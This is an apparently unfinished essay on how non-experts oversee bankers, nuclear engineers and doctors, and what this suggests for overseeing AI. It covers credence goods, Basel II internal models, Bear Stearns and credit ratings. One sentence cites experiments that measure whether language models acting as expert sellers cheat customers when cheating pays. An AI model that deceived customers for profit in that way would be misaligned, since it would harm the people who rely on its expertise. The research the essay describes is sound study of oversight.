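# How non-experts have overseen experts in finance, nuclear power and medicine, and what this shows about overseeing AI

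## Why it is hard to oversee someone whose work you cannot check

Lay oversight is the supervision of specialists by people who cannot fully judge the work themselves. The overseer is whoever must approve, limit or stop the specialist's work, which may be a regulator, a board, a court or sometimes one person. For example, a government agency licenses a nuclear reactor, and a hospital's directors answer for its surgeons, though both know less about the work than the people doing it. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) traces the problem to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

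Some overseers have no training in the field. The General Medical Council (GMC), which registers doctors in the United Kingdom, reserves half the seats on its governing council for lay members, and the law bars anyone who holds a medical qualification from taking one. Most hospital directors also have little or no medical training. Other overseers are well trained but still cannot fully check the work. A bank examiner with a long career in finance may have to review a risk model that a team of mathematicians took years to build. Engineers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) know reactors well, but they cannot redo a manufacturer's whole design.

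The useful measure is the capability gap, which is how far the overseen party's skill exceeds the overseer's on a given task. The gap varies by task, so the same bank examiner can judge farm loans well and not understand derivatives. An examiner in that position may also be more likely to miss the gap than a lay member of a medical council, who knows she is not a surgeon.

### Seeing, judging and acting

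Oversight capacity has three parts: access (the overseer can see the work), evaluation (the overseer can judge it) and authority (the overseer can act on the judgement). An overseer needs all three, but can have any two without the third.

An overseer needs access to evidence about the work. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the everyday example of drivers who advise each other to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. Without the old part, even a customer who knows engines and can refuse to pay cannot tell whether the garage replaced anything. An overseer also needs to be able to evaluate the evidence. Suppose a hospital board receives a list of every death after surgery and can close the operating theatre. If no director can tell whether the surgeon is poor or the patients were unusually sick, the list and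 the power to close the theatre are of little use.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reviews reactor safety for the NRC but by design has no authority. Its role under the law is to advise, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page, so the commissioners can license a reactor even if the committee objects.

An overseer can also have all three and still not act. This is easily mistaken for a failure to understand, since the bank collapses or the patients die either way. But the two failures need very different remedies, because better training won't help if a regulator understood the danger and let it pass.

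### Credence goods

A buyer who cannot judge something before buying it can often judge it afterwards. Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives three examples: drivers already know what petrol is, shoppers inspect clothes before paying, and drinkers learn about a wine by drinking it. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added another category, credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them.

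Repairs are the standard example. Chiu and Karni (2020) explain in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* that the customer can tell afterwards that the service was sufficient, because the car runs, but not whether it was necessary. This problem arises because the seller knows more than the buyer, and the same seller both diagnoses the fault and gets paid for fixing it.

There is evidence that sellers take advantage of buyers who know less than they do. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Abuse may not explain the whole gap, since doctors' families may be healthier or warier of surgery. Chiu and Karni describe clearer evidence from a field experiment with taxis in Athens, where drivers took passengers who seemed not to know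 the best route on significantly longer detours.

Whether competition prevents this kind of fraud depends on the assumptions. In Chiu and Karni's model, two garages charge the same hourly price and differ only in the length of their queues, and every equilibrium involves some fraud. Dulleck and Kerschbamer find that honest selling can emerge under three conditions. Customers must be alike. Diagnosis and repair must be so much cheaper together that the customer stays with whoever made the diagnosis. And the customer must either be able to verify which repair she received or have legal protection against an insufficient one. If any of these conditions is relaxed, the inefficiencies return. The last condition is the one that matters for oversight, because neither verification nor liability requires the customer to understand engines.

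Regulators are in one way worse off than the garage's customer, who finds out that a repair was too small when the car fails to start. Regulators learn little from a year without failures, because a reactor with too thin a safety margin can run for years exactly like a sound one, and so can a bank with too little capital (the part of its funding that absorbs losses before its lenders lose anything).

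### Why learning the subject is not enough

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued that laypeople cannot, as a general policy, study enough to check experts' claims for themselves. He holds that a layperson can rationally believe a claim if she has good reason to think the expert has good reasons for it, even if she could not do the research herself and cannot assess, or perhaps even follow, the evidence. If she could not, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more. Hardwig therefore concludes that being rational sometimes means refusing to think for oneself.

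Experts also rely on work they cannot check, even inside their own fields. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of its authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. A layperson can check one expert by asking another, but as Hardwig points out, this only extends her reliance on experts. Similarly, it is useful for a regulator to hire its own engineers, but its commissioners then depend on those engineers.

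Hardwig goes further and says that a layperson may raise objections but must let the expert judge whether they are any good. The exceptions are doubts about whether the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. This advice fits overseers badly, because a regulator who followed it strictly would approve nearly everything. Willard (1990), in *Authority*, recognized that public decision-makers cannot avoid depending on experts, but close off debate when they defer to them. He did not think that telling everyone to master complex fields was a satisfactory solution.

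A regulator can partly avoid this problem because, unlike Hardwig's layperson, it is deciding what to permit rather than what to believe. It can refuse to license a reactor because the applicant has not shown that it is safe, even if the regulator does not believe it is dangerous.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman thinks Hardwig gave too little weight to the possibility that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have her own reasons for trusting one expert over another. He lists five sources of such evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts (including credentials), their interests and their track records. Goldman's novice is choosing between two experts who disagree, but an overseer often hears from only one, such as the bank or the reactor's builder. Several practical methods of oversight therefore begin by finding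 a second expert.

Experts' arguments give a novice limited help, because most of the premises lie inside the specialty. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, that is some sign of who knows more, though a polished speaker can give the same impression without the knowledge. Overseers draw on this kind of evidence when they require experts to give reasons, whether in a court's cross-examination or in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence by which a developer or operator must show that a system is safe enough. Lawmakers do this too. In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, senators gave the NRC 15 days to justify every regulation or guidance document it had materially changed or eliminated under a presidential order. They also asked for the formal objections that NRC staff had filed, which was shrewd because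 a dissenting engineer can point out a weakness that no senator would find alone.

Agreement among experts is the basis of second opinions, peer review and advisory committees. Its value depends on how the experts came to agree, and Goldman shows this with probabilities. Let H be the claim that a design is safe. When expert X endorses H, the novice should multiply the odds of H by

P(X endorses H | H true) / P(X endorses H | H false).

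When expert Y then agrees, the novice should multiply again by

P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, H true) / P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, H false).

Suppose expert X endorses 90% of safe designs and 30% of unsafe ones. X's endorsement then triples the odds that a design is safe. If a second expert, Y, is just as accurate and works independently, Y's agreement triples the odds again, to nine times their starting value. But if Y goes along with X 80% of the time whether or not the design is safe, Y's agreement is equally likely either way and adds no information, and neither would the agreement of a hundred others who follow X in the same way. Even if Y is not fully independent, Y's agreement is useful as long as Y would sometimes have caught an error that X missed, but it is hard for a novice to know whether that is so.

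Goldman treats credentials as an indirect form of agreement among experts, because established experts certify newcomers who have mastered what the profession considers fundamental. Licensing relies on this, as does the use of outside certifiers, who grade a product or a firm so that others do not have to. But a whole profession can be wrong about its own skill. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the real expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt despite their many credentials.

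An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Distortion may not explain the whole difference, since companies may also prefer to fund studies of drugs they expect to do well. Conflict-of-interest rules and seats for independent directors rest on this kind of evidence, as does the separation of doctors from pharmacies, which keeps prescribers from profiting on drug sales. None of this helps much when a whole field shares a bias, for instance because its funding depends on looking successful to outsiders.

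Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only an expert can assess today. Few people could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such questions right evidently has expertise, even if the novice never learns how they do it. Regulators use this evidence when they compare a bank's forecast losses with its actual ones. Hospitals use it when they count deaths after surgery, as investigators did after children died in heart operations at Bristol in the 1980s and 1990s. The method needs many results that arrive early enough to act on, and severe reactor accidents are too rare to provide much of a record.

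Fixed limits, such as a cap on how much a bank may borrow, are not on the list because they restrict the specialist without requiring the overseer to decide whom to trust.

### Who oversaw whom

The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation share the supervision of American banks with a third agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and examiners from all three inspect banks from the inside. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees securities markets and firms, and before the 2008 crisis it also supervised the largest investment banks, including Bear Stearns. Each bank also has a board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive but meets only periodically and learns most of what it knows from the bank's managers.

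The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has five commissioners who serve five-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. They set policy, write regulations and issue orders to licensed companies, while a large technical staff does the detailed reviews. The commissioners' backgrounds vary a good deal. David Wright had been a mayor, a state legislator and a utility regulator in South Carolina (Energy Aspects, *Commissioner David Wright*). Douglas Weaver began as a reactor engineer and spent nearly 20 years on the NRC's staff (NRC, *Commissioner Douglas W. Weaver*).

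The advisory committee is independent of that staff and reports directly to the commissioners, who appoint its members. A presidential order of May 2025 cut its functions to the minimum that the law requires. A rule announced in November 2026 will concentrate its reviews on novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee still needs members with the right expertise for this narrower job. It had nine members in 2026. The NRC disclosed that the only one with primary expertise in advanced reactor fuels was not seeking another term after May 2027, and filling a seat can take a year.

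In medicine, the hospital board answers for the institution and relies on senior doctors to tell it how other doctors are doing. At the national level, doctors are regulated by the General Medical Council (GMC). According to the GMC's *Council, affiliates and co-opted members* page, its council has six doctors and six lay members, who set strategy and oversee the regulator's work. The lay members therefore oversee doctors only indirectly, through the regulator. Until 2009, members elected by doctors held the majority.

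### The question about AI

AI systems now do work that the people responsible for them cannot fully check, and the gap in ability may keep growing. The question is whether the methods that let outsiders supervise bankers, reactor engineers and surgeons would also work for AI, and which of them depend on something that AI takes away, such as a second expert who is really independent of the first. Economists have begun to test a small part of this. In the experiments in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), language models act as expert sellers of a credence good, which is a product or service whose quality buyers cannot judge even after buying it. The experiments measure how much customers trust the models and how honest the models are when they can profit from cheating.

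The answer also depends on how oversight is lost. In a gradual loss, the overseer's access, ability to evaluate the work or authority shrinks over years, so someone who measured it along the way could see the decline and respond. In a sudden loss, an overseer who could still catch serious errors loses that ability within days or months, perhaps because the specialists adopt a tool that the overseer's checks do not fit. In some cases, the overseer never had the capacity. The date of a disaster does not show which of these happened, since a bank can fail over a weekend after ten years in which nobody outside it could have judged its risks.

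## Regulating banks by their own risk models

Regulators who cannot measure a bank's risks can let the bank measure them and then check how it does so. In the 2000s, regulators in many countries began to set capital requirements this way, using the risk models that banks build and run themselves, known as internal models. A bank knows its borrowers far better than any outsider, but it needs less capital if it reports less risk.

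Under the Basel I agreement of 1988, which an international committee of central banks and regulators drew up, a bank multiplied each asset by a fixed risk weight, added up the results and held capital of at least 8% of the total. An ordinary corporate loan had a weight of 100%, so a bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to a company, however risky the company was. Riskier companies pay more interest, which gave banks a reason to prefer them. The committee designed Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, to remove that incentive by tying capital to the estimated risk of each borrower. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses German loan records to test whether it succeeded.

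### From a default estimate to required capital

The calculation starts with the probability of default (PD), the bank's estimate of the chance that a particular company will default within the next year. A bank typically works out how past defaults related to figures in companies' accounts, such as debt and profit, and applies the result to its current borrowers. The bank can also consider softer information, such as the quality of a company's managers. Loan officers can override the model, but if they do so too often, the regulator may ask for a better model.

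In the simpler version of the system, the "foundation" approach, the bank estimates only the PD and the regulator supplies everything else. For a company with a turnover above €50 million, the capital required per euro lent is

K = 1.06 × LGD × (D − PD) × A

where D is the borrower's chance of default in a terrible year:

D = N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ).

The terms have the following meanings:

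- LGD, the loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults. The standard value is 45%.
- N is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a score into a probability, and G is its inverse, which converts a probability into a score.
- R measures how closely borrowers' fortunes follow the general economy. It equals 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD), so it falls from about 24% for the safest companies to 12% for the riskiest.
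- G(0.999) stands for a year so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse.
- A adjusts for the length of the loan, since a longer loan has more time to go bad. It equals (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b), where M is the loan's maturity in years and b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)².
- 1.06 is a general uplift that the committee added to keep the total capital in the banking system near its earlier level.

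The formula subtracts PD from D because banks should cover average losses out of their income and provisions, and use capital for losses beyond the average. In practice, banks divide K by 8% to get a risk weight, multiply it by the size of the loan, add up the results for all their loans and hold capital equal to 8% of the total. For a single loan, dividing by 8% and multiplying by 8% cancel out, so the capital required is K times the size of the loan.

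The median PD in the German data was 0.38%. At that value R is about 0.22, and the company's chance of default rises to 8.3% in the terrible year. Subtracting the PD leaves 7.9%, and multiplying by the 45% loss gives 3.6%. With the standard maturity of 2.5 years, A is 1.37, which raises the figure to 4.9%, and the uplift raises it to 5.19%. The bank needs €5.19 of capital for every €100 it lends without collateral, compared with €8 under the fixed weight.

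Behn and colleagues found that PDs were 22 to 29% lower when they determined a bank's capital than when they did not. If the bank's estimate of 0.38% is 22% too low, the correct PD is 0.49% and the bank should hold €5.85. If it is 29% too low, the correct PD is 0.54% and the bank should hold €6.09. The error therefore cuts required capital by about 11 to 15%. Lowering a PD by a tenth of a percentage point saves much more capital on a very safe company than on a risky one, because the curve that links PD to capital is steepest where PDs are lowest.

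### How German supervisors checked the models

Before a German bank could use its own model to set its capital, it had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years, and supervisors had to examine and approve the model. The bank also had to submit a plan for moving nearly all of its loans to the new system, usually within five years. Once supervisors had approved the models for a portfolio, every loan in it moved to the new system permanently, so the bank could not pick out only the loans that would save it the most. Every year, the bank had to compare its estimates with actual defaults and adjust any model that did not fit.

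Supervisors could not examine all the models at once, because many banks had more than 100, with thousands of parameters. They took applications roughly in order of arrival. Errors in a single model are also hard to detect. If a model gives 1,000 companies a 0.38% probability of default (PD), it predicts about four defaults a year. If the true PD is 0.54%, there will be about five. One extra default could be chance, so it could take many years of data to show that the model was wrong.

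### The same company at two banks

The slow approvals made a good test possible. For several years, the 45 German banks that had chosen internal models had some loans under the new system and others still waiting under the old one. They reported PDs for both, but only the PDs under the new system affected how much capital they had to hold. Some companies borrowed from two of these banks at the same time, with one loan under each system. A PD describes the company rather than the loan, so both banks should have arrived at about the same number.

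Behn and colleagues used data from the credit register of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, which records loans of at least €1.5 million. The data for 2008 to 2012 included about 238,000 yearly records of loans under approved models and 59,000 of loans still under fixed weights. For the same company in the same year, the estimated probability of default was 22 to 29% lower under approved models, and the result held after allowing for differences between banks.

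Loans under the new system had a lower reported probability of default (PD) but defaulted more often. Banks reported an average PD of 1.8% for these loans, and 2.6% defaulted. For loans under fixed weights, the same banks reported 2.6%, and 2.2% defaulted. The German recession at the start of the period doesn't fully explain why the forecasts under the new system were too optimistic, because those PDs were too low in every year, including during the recovery, while the same banks' PDs for loans under fixed weights were about right or slightly too high.

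The errors were largest for the borrowers that looked safest. The researchers divided the loans under approved models into four equal groups by reported PD, with the following results.

| Reported PD | Actual defaults compared with reported PD | Capital per €100 using reported PDs | Capital per €100 using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | almost 10 times as high | €1.90 | €6.10 |
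| 0.1 to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4 to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Required capital for the uncollateralised part of these loans would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher if it had been calculated from actual default rates instead of the banks' PDs. The safest-looking group accounts for €24.4 billion of that increase. The earlier example gave a much smaller difference of 12.5 to 17.5%, but it compared one bank's PD with another's for a typical company, while the 76% compares PDs with actual defaults across all the loans. The 76% is a rough estimate of how far the requirement was too low. It does not measure how much capital the banks lacked, since banks often hold more than they must.

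The underestimates came mostly from new lending. Approved models underestimated defaults in 2009 by 0.8 percentage points more for loans granted in the year after the reform than for loans granted in the year before it. In 2010 the difference was 1 percentage point. Loans under fixed weights showed no such difference. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimated probability of default (PD) did not change significantly. A supervisor would have noticed a sudden drop in an existing loan's PD, but a new loan had no earlier PD to compare against.

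The supervisors' examinations had some value, since the approved models were better than the others at predicting which companies would default. But the approved models underestimated the overall level of risk, and that estimate determines how much capital a bank must hold.

### Whether the banks knew

Interest rates are the best evidence that they did. Banks charged an average of 8.8% on loans under the new system and 7.9% on other loans, and the rate was higher even for the same company in the same year. A bank that believed a borrower was safer would have no obvious reason to charge it more. The credit register does not record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayment patterns and the interest payments in companies' accounts. They could do this for only about 11,800 yearly records, but their other results were similar in that smaller group.

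They also found that banks underreported PDs more when they had more to gain from it, either because they had less capital to spare or because they depended more on lending for their income. Larger banks underreported PDs less than smaller ones, which fits this pattern less well. The researchers conclude that banks reduced their capital by using the discretion the rules gave them, but they do not accuse anyone of outright fraud.

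One more innocent explanation is honest error. Suppose five banks assess a company honestly but make different mistakes. The most optimistic bank is likely to offer the best terms and win the loan, so the estimated probabilities of default on new loans will be too low even if no bank deliberately lowers them. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but a bank that won loans through optimism should have charged less interest, and these banks charged more.

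Another possibility is that the rules were too rigid. A bank that often overrode an approved model would attract attention, but it could change its interest rates freely, so the interest rates may have kept up with new information while the PDs did not. To test this, the researchers looked at banks that used the "advanced" approach, which had more freedom because they also estimated the loss given default and other terms in the formula. Their risk weights were lower, yet their losses were higher. This is only weak evidence against rigidity, because the differences tended to lose statistical significance with the full set of controls, and because PDs were further off under the simpler approach in the last three years of the data.

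The reason supervisors let this continue is less clear. They may not have noticed, they may have grown too close to the banks, or they may have knowingly accepted lower capital to encourage lending. The study cannot fully separate these explanations, but the researchers doubt the last one because senior regulators later called the problem unwelcome and set out to fix it. Supervisors also did not see the interest rates on individual loans, and they assessed models one at a time, while the researchers could look at all of them together. On balance, supervisors seem more likely to have failed to understand the problem than to have understood it and failed to act. They could have avoided some of this failure, since the researchers worked out the interest rates by combining two databases that the Bundesbank already had.

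The later Basel III rules limit how far a bank's own models can reduce its required capital, and in 2017 the European Central Bank began a review of internal models that involved about 100 staff and more than 200 on-site examinations. Behn and colleagues doubt that more staff, or even models built by the supervisors, would solve the problem. Once required capital depends on a model, banks have a reason to change their lending in ways that make the model less accurate, whoever built it. But Behn and colleagues do not claim that the reform did more harm than good. Banks that adopted internal models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, and the researchers did not weigh that benefit against the lower capital.

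### Bear Stearns and the SEC's voluntary program

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had a different problem with Bear Stearns, because its staff noticed many of the risks in advance. Until 2004, no regulator supervised the largest American investment banks as whole groups. That year the SEC created the voluntary Consolidated Supervised Entities program. Firms that joined accepted group-wide supervision, and in return their brokerage arms could use their own mathematical models to calculate their capital. Joining also helped firms avoid the restrictions that Europe placed on groups without a group-wide supervisor at home. The SEC directly supervised five firms: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

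Most of what the public knows about the program comes from *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an audit by the SEC's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, at the request of Senator Charles Grassley. The auditors knew they lacked the expertise for parts of the subject, so they hired a finance professor, Albert Kyle, to study Bear Stearns's models and the SEC's internal notes.

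The program had a staff of about 25, and a team of three monitored each firm. The SEC was supposed to inspect a firm before admitting it, to verify what the firm had said about its risk controls. It admitted four of the five firms before completing the inspections. In November 2005, it admitted Bear Stearns before its inspectors had sent the firm their formal list of deficiencies. In March 2007, the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, moved responsibility for inspections to the Division of Trading and Markets, which ran the program. The division completed no inspections in the next 18 months.

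The division's staff met Bear Stearns regularly and knew that it had been buying more and more mortgage securities for years, sometimes beyond its own internal limits. They also knew that it had borrowed heavily. By the end, it had about $33 of assets for every dollar of shareholders' money. The staff knew, too, that the firm's risk managers were short of staff and specialised in exotic derivatives while the firm was moving into mortgages. According to Kyle, the risk managers had still not finished reviewing the mortgage models when the firm collapsed.

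Another weakness was that Bear Stearns calculated the value at risk it reported to the SEC with its risk managers' models, while its traders used their own. Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio should not exceed over a given period with a given probability. Kyle concluded that the firm used it more for reporting to regulators than for managing its risks. Even a regulator who checked the calculations perfectly might not have known how much risk the traders thought they were taking.

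In 2006 the staff looked into problems at a Bear Stearns subsidiary and, in Kyle's view, identified exactly the kinds of risk that became the American subprime mortgage crisis less than a year later. But they did not press the firm to plan for a collapse of the subprime market or to reduce its holdings. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that, throughout the program, staff discussed risks that turned out to matter but did not make the firm act on them.

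Throughout its time in the program, Bear Stearns reported a capital ratio above the 10% minimum the SEC expected, even in the week it collapsed. The auditors did not recalculate the firm's figures. In early March 2008 the firm also held $21 billion in cash and easily sold securities, against a required $5 billion. But the SEC had assumed that a firm could always borrow against good collateral. In the week of 10 March, rumours spread and lenders refused to lend to Bear Stearns even against such collateral. The Federal Reserve provided emergency funding through the bank JP Morgan on Friday 14 March, and JP Morgan agreed to buy the firm two days later.

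As in Germany, interest rates had been a better guide than the capital ratio. By March 2008, investors demanded 4.6 percentage points more interest on one of the firm's ten-year bonds than the government paid, and in this case the regulator could see the rate. The auditors recommended that the SEC identify which such signals should require a firm to raise capital even if its official ratio looks healthy.

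### Why the SEC did not act

The Division of Trading and Markets called the audit fundamentally flawed. It complained that the auditors had relied on informal staff notes and not interviewed its senior managers, and that Kyle had spent only three hours with its staff. The auditors replied that they had consulted the division throughout and that it had left two sets of their questions unanswered. The division still accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it.

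The division's reply also helps to explain why it did so little. It thought the SEC's job was to check that Bear Stearns measured and controlled its risks properly, not to tell the firm what business to be in. This is a natural position for a regulator that works through a firm's own models, but it lets a firm make an enormous bet on mortgages as long as it measures the bet. The staff also doubted the firm's measurements, and did not press those doubts hard enough either.

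Cox blamed the law in the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), saying that voluntary regulation does not work because firms could leave whenever they liked and no agency had specific legal authority over them. The division had told the auditors that it had always believed it could order a firm to raise capital or shrink. Both may be right, since a power to give orders is less effective if the firm can respond by leaving. But Kyle found no sign that the division had even informally pressed Bear Stearns to raise capital before March 2008, so the division never found out how much authority it had.

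Firmer supervision might not have saved the firm. The SEC Office of Inspector General said it had not tried to determine what caused the collapse and had no specific evidence that any of the failings it found had contributed. The division compared itself to someone who builds a ten-foot levee where the international standard is eight feet and then faces a fifteen-foot flood. The comparison is a reasonable defence of the capital and cash requirements, because hardly any regulator had planned for lenders refusing good collateral, but a poor defence of ignoring the mortgage holdings, which the staff had watched grow for years.

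Cox announced the end of the program on 26 September 2008. By then Lehman Brothers had announced it would file for bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to be sold, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were moving to Federal Reserve supervision.

### American guidance on checking models since 2011

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) published joint guidance on how banks should check their own models, known by its Federal Reserve reference number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

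The central idea in the new text is "effective challenge", which means that objective experts examine a model critically and get it changed if necessary. They need enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank for others to listen. Bear Stearns' risk managers lacked at least the expertise and the independence, since they knew little about mortgage securities and sat at the same desk as the traders.

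Under SR 26-2, a bank should normally validate a model before using it. Validators examine the model's design and assumptions and compare its output with actual outcomes, and the bank then keeps monitoring it in case conditions change. If the bank urgently needs a model, it can start using it earlier, with closer monitoring or limits on its use. It should also validate models it buys, even though the seller may keep the code and data secret. This makes the regulator's task more manageable, because an examiner who could not rebuild a model can still ask who challenged it and what changed as a result. But the people who challenge the model work for the bank, and the German results show how inaccurate a bank's estimates can become when lower ones save it money.

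The guidance also has limited force. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor checking leads to a violation of the law or to unsafe practices. Unlike the firms in the SEC's program, banks cannot opt out of supervision.

SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and simpler forms of AI, but not generative AI, which produces content such as text and computer code, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies excluded both because they are new and changing quickly. They may also be harder to check by comparing predictions with outcomes. A bank can compare the default probabilities it gave a thousand companies with the number that default, but if it uses a language model to write credit assessments, there may be no single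 number to compare with the outcome.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, says the agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Under SR 26-2, each bank decides which controls are suitable for these systems as part of its general risk management.

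## Relying on outside certifiers: credit ratings of mortgage securities

An overseer who cannot judge a financial product and has no reason to trust the seller's models can turn to a third party. For bonds, this is usually a credit rating agency. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch grade debts from AAA, the safest, down to C. Before 2008, they also graded huge numbers of securities built from American mortgages, which few buyers could have analysed themselves.

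Investors, regulators and bank executives relied on the grades. Some investors could buy only securities above a certain grade. Under the Basel capital rules, banks needed only half as much capital for AAA securities as for other investment-grade ones (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009, *The Economics of Structured Finance*). Citigroup's chief executive told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the panel that investigated the crisis for the US government, that a position of many billions of dollars in highly rated mortgage securities would not have caught his attention. The commission concluded that major firms and investors had "blindly relied" on the agencies.

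Sellers of securities paid for the ratings that buyers relied on, which created a conflict of interest. In 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from rating structured products such as mortgage securities, compared with 32% from its traditional business of rating corporate bonds. The three agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that most of the increase came from complex products.

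### Making safe securities out of risky loans

A bank can sell risky loans to cautious investors by pooling the loans and selling the pool in tranches, slices that take losses in a fixed order. Coval and colleagues explain this with two loans. Each has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. The junior tranche takes the first dollar of losses, so it pays nothing if either loan defaults. The senior tranche pays nothing only if both loans default.

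If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, and the junior tranche fails 19% of the time. The total risk is unchanged, since both the tranches' failure rates and the loans' default rates add up to 20%, but half the money is now in a tranche much safer than either loan.

This depends on the loans not defaulting together. If p is each loan's chance of default and ρ is the correlation between the defaults, the senior tranche fails with probability

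p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

With p at 10%, that gives 1% when ρ is 0, 2.8% when ρ is 0.2 and 10% when ρ is 1. In the last case the senior tranche is as risky as a single loan and the pooling has achieved nothing. (Reactor engineers have the same worry about backup systems that a single event can disable together.)

Junior tranches are harder to sell, so banks pooled those as well. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a security backed by a pool of debts, and a CDO made from the tranches of other CDOs is a CDO-squared. Suppose a bank pools two independent junior tranches, each with a 19% chance of failing, and slices the pool again. The new senior tranche fails only if both original junior tranches fail, which has a 3.6% chance of happening. Of the four dollars originally lent, three are now in securities safer than the loans behind them.

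But now suppose that the true default rate is 20%:

| | Loans default 10% of the time | Loans default 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Senior tranche of two loans | 1% | 4% |
| Junior tranche of two loans | 19% | 36% |
| Senior tranche of two pooled junior tranches | 3.6% | 13% |

The loans are twice as risky as expected, while the two senior tranches are about four times as risky as expected. Wrongly assuming that tranches fail independently can understate the risk even more. If the two junior tranches always fail together, the senior tranche made from them fails 19% of the time. It is then nearly twice as risky as the original loans, even though nobody misjudged any borrower's risk.

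### Inputs that outsiders could not check

Coval and colleagues also simulated a larger case, with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and defaults had a correlation of 0.2 within a pool and zero between pools. The senior tranche of each pool, which lost money only after the pool's losses passed 12%, earned a AAA rating. The middle tranche, which took losses between 6% and 12%, earned the lowest investment grade. The researchers then combined the 40 middle tranches into a new pool and sliced it at the same points. Even the middle tranche of the new pool earned a AAA rating.

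They then raised the bonds' default rate to 10%. The senior tranches of the original pools lost only 0.01% of their expected payoff, but the AAA middle tranche of the second round lost half. Even a rate of 7.5% would have cut that tranche's rating from AAA to the BBB range. Raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.6 also hurt the tranche, which lost a quarter of its expected payoff.

The rating scale required more precision than anyone could have had. In Fitch's data on corporate bonds, all ten investment grades fit between annual default rates of 0.02% and 0.75%. Agencies could ignore correlation between defaults when they rated ordinary bonds, because they rated each bond separately. They had little history on subprime mortgages, which go to borrowers with weak credit. Lenders made $97 billion of these loans in 1996 and about $600 billion in 2006. By 2006, according to Moody's figures, 55%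 of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) by value were built from other structured securities, compared with 2.6% in 1998.

Moody's, S&P and Fitch rated CDOs with software that relied on versions of the same statistical model, so a second agency's opinion added less than it seemed to. This is an example of the problem Alvin Goldman described, in which experts agree because they share a source.

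One investor found a serious weakness just by asking questions. On a conference call in March 2007, an employee of the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch what drove its subprime model. Fitch's staff named borrowers' credit scores and house prices, which they assumed would keep rising by a few percent a year. When he asked what would happen if prices stayed flat for a long time, they said the model would start to break down. They said it would break down completely if prices fell by 1 or 2%, and the damage might reach AA or AAA tranches. The caller could learn this without understanding the model's mathematics. Other buyers could have asked the same questions years earlier, but by the time of the call, sales of these products were already near their peak.

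### How the ratings performed

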